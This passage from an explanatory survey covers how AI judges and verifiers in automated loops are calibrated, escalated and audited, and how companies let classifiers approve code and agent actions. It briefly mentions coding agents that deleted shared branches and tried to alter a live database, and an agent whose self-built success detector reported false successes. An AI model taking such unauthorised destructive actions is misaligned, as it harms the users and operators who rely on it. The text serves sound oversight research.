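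Luo and Gao recommend measuring $J$ again after any change to the product, its users, the guidelines, the way people label, the judge's instructions or the model behind it. They keep two kinds of labelled set for this. A fixed set tests each new version of the judge on the same conversations, so any change in the score comes from the judge. A second set of recent conversations reveals changes in the work, such as customers asking new things, but can't by itself show whether the judge or the work has changed.

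An evaluator's error rates can change even when nobody modifies it. Li and colleagues describe a study of a robot that sometimes left an object hovering instead of putting it down. Improving the robot's control program raised its success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%, but the same AI judge then accepted 50.0% of the hovering failures, up from 31.1%, because more of the remaining ones happened where the judge had a poor view. The system still became safer to rely on, because accepted hovering failures fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all runs.

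### The missing measurement of whole loops

An audit of an evaluator doesn't fully describe the loop around it, because the loop also determines which drafts the evaluator sees and how many retries are allowed, and it may reuse the changes it accepts. The direct test is to run the whole loop and have an independent reviewer check a random sample of the changes it accepted. Li and colleagues found no study that had measured how many changes accepted by a whole loop fail such a check.

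The survey covers programs that act in the physical world, where an independent check may need a robot and a person to reset it. In software, METR's study of maintainers comes closer, but it didn't measure a loop because its agents had only one attempt at each patch.

In the nearest case in the survey, an agent practising simulated robot tasks had to build its own success detector, which it tuned on sixteen attempts. The detector then reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. Each reported success ended the attempt and went into the agent's memory as a fact. The agent's final score was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two other runs of the same setup. Sixteen attempts were far too few to test the detector, but checking even ten of the first successes it reported would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

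Li and colleagues want researchers to report the share of accepted drafts that an independent check rejects, along with the sample size, the check used and an uncertainty range. This error rate is measured on drafts the loop produced, so researchers don't need to search for wrong ones. If reviewers found faults in 30 of 300 randomly chosen accepted drafts, the rate would be 10%, with a range from 7% to 14%. That figure would apply only to the loop as tested, with the same generator, tasks and limit on attempts.

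## Deciding when to accept and when to escalate

A loop that accepts some drafts automatically and escalates the rest to people can release a wrong draft if the evaluator accepts it or if a person approves it after escalation.

Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 drafts, of which 200 are wrong. It escalates 85% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the correct ones. People then review 250 drafts, and the loop releases 30 wrong drafts that nobody has read. If the reviewers miss the errors in 20% of the 170 wrong drafts, another 34 are released. The reviewers therefore approved more than half of the 64 wrong drafts released.

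A reviewer's approval is also weaker evidence here that a draft is correct than the evaluator's acceptance. Of the 750 drafts that the evaluator accepts, 4% are wrong. If the reviewers approve all 80 correct drafts they see along with the 34 wrong ones, 30% of the drafts they approve are wrong, because escalated drafts are wrong much more often.

If $c$ is the share of wrong drafts that the evaluator escalates and $m$ is the share of those that reviewers miss, the share of wrong drafts released is

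$$(1-c) + cm$$

The table applies this to four policies, with reviewers missing 20% each time.

| Policy | Drafts reviewed | Wrong drafts released unseen | Wrong drafts released after review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate nothing | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Escalate 85% of wrong and 10% of correct drafts | 250 | 30 | 34 | 64 |
| Escalate 95% of wrong and 30% of correct drafts | 430 | 10 | 38 | 48 |
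| Escalate everything | 1,000 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Reviewing everything takes four times as much work as the second policy and still releases 40 wrong drafts, probably more, because the drafts that fool the evaluator may also be harder for people to judge. Halving the reviewers' miss rate under the second policy would reduce the number of wrong drafts released from 64 to 47, about the same reduction as the third policy gets by adding 180 reviews. If the extra reviews made people less careful, so that they missed 29% of wrong drafts instead of 20%, the third policy would release more wrong drafts than the second.

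For a single draft, a review is worth its cost if

$$\text{chance the draft is wrong} > \frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{harm of a wrong release} \times (1-m)}$$

If a review costs £10, a wrong release costs £500 and reviewers catch 80% of wrong drafts, the loop should escalate any draft with more than a 2.5% chance of being wrong. This calculation ignores correct drafts that the reviewer sends back. To apply the rule, the loop needs a confidence score for each verdict, and the score must match how often verdicts with that score are right.

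### Setting a threshold on a judge's confidence

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to choose a confidence threshold with a statistical guarantee. In the paper, AI judges compare two answers and predict which one people would prefer. If a judge's confidence is below the threshold, its verdict doesn't count and the comparison goes to a stronger judge.

Models usually assign too high a probability to their own verdicts. On one set of comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people 72% of the time, and its probabilities were off by about 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues instead ask the judge the same question up to five times, each time with a different set of example verdicts in the prompt, to imitate different human annotators. They average the answers, so confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree. This reduced the average error to 9.5 points.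 With random labels on the examples, the error was 11.3 points, so most of the improvement came from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating real people.

The researchers set the threshold using about 500 comparisons labelled by people. They begin with a very strict threshold and loosen it step by step. At each step they count how many of the verdicts that clear the threshold differ from the human labels, then calculate the highest true disagreement rate that is plausible given that count. They stop before this rate exceeds the limit. For example, if the limit is 20% and 200 verdicts clear the threshold, at most 32 of them (16%) can differ from the human labels. The four-point margin is needed because the disagreement rate in the sample may be lower than the true rate.

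The resulting guarantee is

$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \text{threshold}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the disagreement rate the user will tolerate. In the experiments, it holds for at least 90% of the calibration samples that a team might happen to draw.

Jung and colleagues then chain several judges, each with its own confidence threshold. Mistral-7B, a small model, judges first. If its confidence in a comparison is below its threshold, the comparison goes to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5's confidence is also too low. If GPT-4 doesn't meet its threshold either, the system gives no verdict.

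On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 alone agreed with people on 77.8% of comparisons. With a target of 80% agreement, the cascade settled 79.1% of the comparisons, and the two cheaper models handled 88.1% of those. With a target of 85%, it settled 63.2%, and on a set of summaries with a target of 90%, it settled 55.7%. It met the 85% and 90% targets in about 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When the researchers set GPT-4's threshold without the margin for chance variation, GPT-4 met those targets only about half of the time.

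The models are old, but the method doesn't depend on them. How much a team saves varies with how it measures confidence. At the 85% target, the version with five simulated annotators cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every comparison. The version with one annotator cost about a third less than GPT-4 and settled 60.9% of comparisons, nearly as many as the version with five.

People also find the comparisons that the cascade leaves unsettled harder to judge. When several people judged the same comparison, an average of 90% chose the majority answer if the cascade had settled it, and 82% if it had not. A reviewer who receives only unsettled comparisons will therefore probably be less reliable than on an ordinary sample.

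The guarantee also covers all confident verdicts together, but a loop needs a guarantee for acceptances alone. Suppose a judge gives confident verdicts on 600 drafts and 90% of them are correct, which leaves 60 mistakes. If it accepted 150 of those drafts and all 60 mistakes were among them, 40% of the acceptances would be wrong. A team can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for acceptances and calibrating it only on drafts the judge accepted.

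### Newer cascades

Later work has improved the confidence measure and tested its limits. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trains a model to estimate confidence. On all four datasets, the same kind of cascade met an 85% target more often with this model than with simulated annotators. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) points out that the guarantee assumes disagreement falls as confidence rises, and that this stops being true when a judge has to pick the best of many answers, as in a loop that draws several drafts and keeps one. To fix this, the paper splits the choice into two stages and calibrates each.

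*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test. JEV is a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text. It costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with about $12 for GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 pairs of answers held out from calibration, a cascade that escalated 31% of pairs from JEV to GPT-6 was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the price.

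The cascade saves less on harder problems. In a live test on two new sets of problems, where JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy but escalated 74% of pairs and cut the cost by only a quarter. The thresholds were set using 100 labelled pairs from each set. With about 100 labels, choosing a threshold without a margin for chance error carries an estimated 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Adding a margin reduces the estimated risk to about 5%.

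A stronger AI judge can miss wrong drafts after escalation, just as people can. Li and colleagues split 4,850 benchmark items by whether JEV's confidence was at least 0.9. JEV was right on 94.7% of the 3,744 confident items, while GPT-6, the stronger judge, was right on only 75.0% of the other 1,106. A cascade with that threshold would make about 200 errors on the items it accepted and 275 on the items it escalated, so nearly six in ten of its errors would be on items the stronger judge had checked. Some of these apparent errors are faults in the benchmarks' labels. Escalating more items wouldn't have helped much either, because on the 2,332 items where JEV was completely certain, the two judges were both right or both wrong on all but two.

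Confidence is least useful when a wrong answer is well presented. JEV's confident verdicts were wrong 1.5% of the time when the better answer was the more elaborately written one, and 7.9% of the time when the worse answer was. On general answers with no reference text for comparison, JEV's average confidence was 0.91, but it was right 53.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

An uninformative confidence score can also make a cascade pointless. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested an open model as the first judge, with a threshold strict enough to keep 97% of the stronger judge's accuracy. The model had to escalate between 92% and 100% of items to the stronger judge. The only harm from this failure is wasted money, because a team that checks the threshold on labelled data will notice it.

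Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-LiteMAS*, put JEV inside a revision loop, where it passes or flags each intermediate draft. A larger model reviews the flagged drafts and writes feedback for the next revision. The researchers planted errors in some drafts. JEV flagged 95.3% of them in mathematics and 91.3% in programming, with false alarms on 4.0% and 6.7% of runs without planted errors. The larger model did only slightly better when it reviewed every draft, at 96.7% and 92.0%.

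Those detection rates probably don't apply to the loop's own mistakes. In the programming runs without planted errors, 14.7% of tasks ended with a wrong program, but JEV flagged only 6.7% of tasks. At least half of the wrong programs therefore came from runs with no flag, so JEV missed those mistakes unless they entered after the last check.

### Why a guarantee for single verdicts fails in a loop

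The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* holds only if new drafts come from the same source as the calibration drafts. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this condition by calibrating on some models' answers and judging others', and the cascade still met its targets more than 90% of the time. But they did not test models that revise their answers in response to the judge.

Repeated attempts alone can make a loop unreliable, even when the evaluator meets its guaranteed error rate on each draft. Suppose an evaluator accepts 5% of wrong drafts and the generator can't solve a task at all. Over 30 independent drafts, the chance that the evaluator accepts at least one is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%. The loop stops at the first draft accepted, and on this task that draft is always wrong.

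Feedback can make this worse, because the false acceptance rate may rise as the generator revises its drafts to satisfy the evaluator. The 5% rate might be accurate for the first round but far too low by the twentieth.

### A stopping rule based on whole runs

*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) accounts for the generator's adaptation to the evaluator by treating each whole run as the unit of evidence. A team first records runs of the loop and uses the reference check to label the draft from every round. The method then compares a draft from round 20 of a new run only with drafts from round 20 of the recorded runs. The generator can adapt in any way during a run, as long as the new run comes from the same process as the recorded ones, because the recorded runs then contain the same kind of adaptation.

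For each new draft, the method calculates an e-value, which measures the evidence that the draft is correct. The e-value is like the payout from a bet. Suppose 99 of the logged drafts from this round were wrong. The method mixes the new draft's score with theirs, and a bettor who can't see which score is new spreads £1 over the 100 positions. The money on the new draft's position pays 100 times the stake.

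If the new draft is wrong too, its score is one more from the same group, so no betting strategy returns more than £1 on average. If it is correct, its score may stand out. A bettor who puts 20p on that position gets £20 back, so the e-value is 20. A wrong draft would produce a payout that large at most one time in 20.

The bettor stakes more on scores that are typical of correct drafts. If $L$ is the estimated number of times more likely a score is from a correct draft than from a wrong one, and the logs contain $w$ wrong drafts from this round, the e-value is

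$$E = (w+1)\,\frac{L_{\text{new}}}{L_{\text{new}} + L_1 + \dots + L_w}$$

A poor estimate of $L$ makes the e-values less useful, but the guarantee still holds because the bettor can't expect to profit when the draft is wrong.

The loop accepts a draft when its e-value is high enough. This is meant to control the false discovery rate, the average share of accepted drafts that are wrong. If the allowance for error is spread evenly over $T$ rounds, accepting one draft on its own requires an e-value of at least $T/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the target rate. For 50 rounds and a 10% target, that is 500. But the formula can't give an e-value above $w+1$, where $w$ is the number of logged runs, so with 100 runs the maximum is 101. The basic rule therefore couldn't accept any drafts until at least five had very high e-values at once.

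Hegazy and colleagues therefore use a second set of labelled runs to find how far they can relax the rule. The usual calibration method assumes that a looser rule always raises the error share, but here a looser rule can also let in correct drafts, which lowers the share. Their version keeps only the settings that would qualify under every possible outcome of the new run, then picks the loosest. If no setting qualifies, the loop accepts nothing.

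The test used an artificial problem in which the evaluator gradually shifts its reward from the right target to a neighbouring wrong one over 50 rounds. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the new method had a rate of 8.2% and a simpler calibration method had 8.5%, so the new method made little difference at that level. The basic rule's error rate was far below the target, so it was stricter than necessary.

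More than 10% of the returned drafts can be wrong even when the false discovery rate is 10%, because a run that returns nothing counts as having no errors. Suppose each run can return one draft, and 40 of 100 runs do so. If 8 of those drafts are wrong, the false discovery rate is 8%, which meets a 10% target, but 20% of the returned drafts are wrong. A team that uses this method should also report how many runs returned a draft.

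### The protein-design test

Hegazy and colleagues also tried the method on a real protein design problem. Some proteins work because of a short fragment with a precise shape. The task is to design the rest of the protein to hold the fragment in that shape.

Either RFdiffusion or Proteina generates eight structures in each round. After the first round, four are new and four continue from a half-finished version of the previous round's top-scoring design, so the evaluator's scores steer the search. Another model, ProteinMPNN, writes eight amino-acid sequences for each structure, and ESMFold quickly predicts how each of the 64 sequences would fold. The evaluator's score rewards confident predictions and penalises differences from the proposed structure, most heavily in the fragment. The top-scoring design becomes the round's draft.

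AlphaFold 3, a slower predictor, was the reference check. A design passed if AlphaFold 3 placed the fragment's atoms within 0.75 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of their intended positions on average and the rest of the structure within 1.5, with high confidence scores. These limits were a judgment call, and no laboratory made the proteins, so "correct" here means only that a design passed this check.

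Over 30 rounds, the evaluator's best score rose quickly and then levelled off. The researchers recorded 300 labelled runs for each generator. They held out one run at a time, used 199 of the others to calculate e-values and 100 to calibrate the rule, and checked which drafts the rule would have accepted. They tried targets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% and allowed each run to return up to 1, 5 or 10 designs. In the paper's graphs, the share of wrong designs rises with the target, and allowing more designs per run makes little difference to it.

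The loop returns fewer designs under a stricter target. Some of this loss comes from the small number of calibration runs, because the method has to count the new run as a wrong acceptance. With 100 calibration runs, a 5% target and one design per run, at most four of those runs can end in a wrong acceptance. With fewer than 19 runs, the method could never accept anything at that target.

Labelling the 300 runs also required 9,000 AlphaFold 3 predictions per generator, while checking a single returned design requires one. If AlphaFold 3 is available when the loop runs, a team could check each returned design before using it. The method is more useful when the reference check is too slow to wait for, such as a laboratory test or an expert's review, but then the thousands of labels are also harder to obtain.

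The guarantee depends on new runs resembling the logged ones, and Hegazy and colleagues acknowledge that in practice they often don't. Their experiment is an easy test of this condition. The 300 design problems were variations on only ten tasks, each with 30 different lengths for the surrounding structure, so the logs for any held-out run contained at least 29 runs on the same fragment. The results don't show whether the guarantee would hold for a new fragment. The logs would also go out of date if the generator changed, as any calibration sample would, or if the evaluator's feedback changed.

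### Automatic approval in deployed products

Companies already let AI systems approve work without statistical guarantees of this kind. Anthropic has made automatic approval the default for its coding agent on most individual and team plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A classifier, rather than the user, checks each action the agent proposes. Such a check has to stop actions like those in Anthropic's own records, where one agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction and another tried to alter a live database.

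*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's RADAR, the largest published case in code review. A change has to pass fixed rules, a model that predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident, and an AI reviewer. The reviewer's confidence must be at least 8 out of 10, and it must find no sign of risk. When AI agents write code from a standard set of instructions, those instructions also need a clean record over the previous 60 days. RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers later reversed the reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the reviewed changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often.

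RADAR selects changes that look safe, so these would probably have caused fewer problems under human review too. The rates also cover every change that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge, so they aren't error rates for automatic approvals. Meta loosened the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50% and saw no loss of safety, but Adams and colleagues give only rates pooled across both thresholds.

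They do give an example target for the risk model on its own, which is to flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 40% of incident-causing changes would be among the 90% of changes that pass unflagged, so a change that passed would be a little under half as risky as the average one.

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI approves 19% of the company's changes with no human reviewer. In a pilot of just over 100 changes, engineers reversed none, but a true reversal rate of nearly 3% could also produce that result. Intercom also reports that engineers reversed 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. Those rates compare changes by who wrote the code rather than who approved it. AI agents contributed to more than 93% of the company's changes, so people must still have approved most of the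 AI-assisted ones.

Vercel, a web-hosting company, gives the most detail about what its evaluator misses. In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) describe a classifier that labels each change as high or low risk. Low-risk changes can merge without human review. The classifier labels 93% of changes affecting data integrity and 92% of those affecting security as high risk, so the other 7% and 8% could merge without review. These figures are not false acceptance rates, because most of those changes are presumably sound.

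Engineers reversed none of the 671 low-risk changes that merged without human review, which makes a true reversal rate above about 0.6% unlikely. They reversed 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed. At that rate, 671 changes would have no reversals about 7% of the time. Engineers also chose which changes to have reviewed, and may have picked the ones they were less sure about. Reversals reflect only mistakes that somebody noticed. None of the three companies reports having people recheck a random sample of the automatically approved changes.

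Vercel's reviewers now handle about 5 changes a week instead of 13, and the share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Reviewers may be more careful with a smaller load, but they may also be seeing a riskier mix of changes. They still approved about 12% of high-risk changes with hardly any scrutiny, the same as before. During the trial, only one change caused an incident that made Vercel restore an earlier version of the site. The classifier had labelled that change high risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it.
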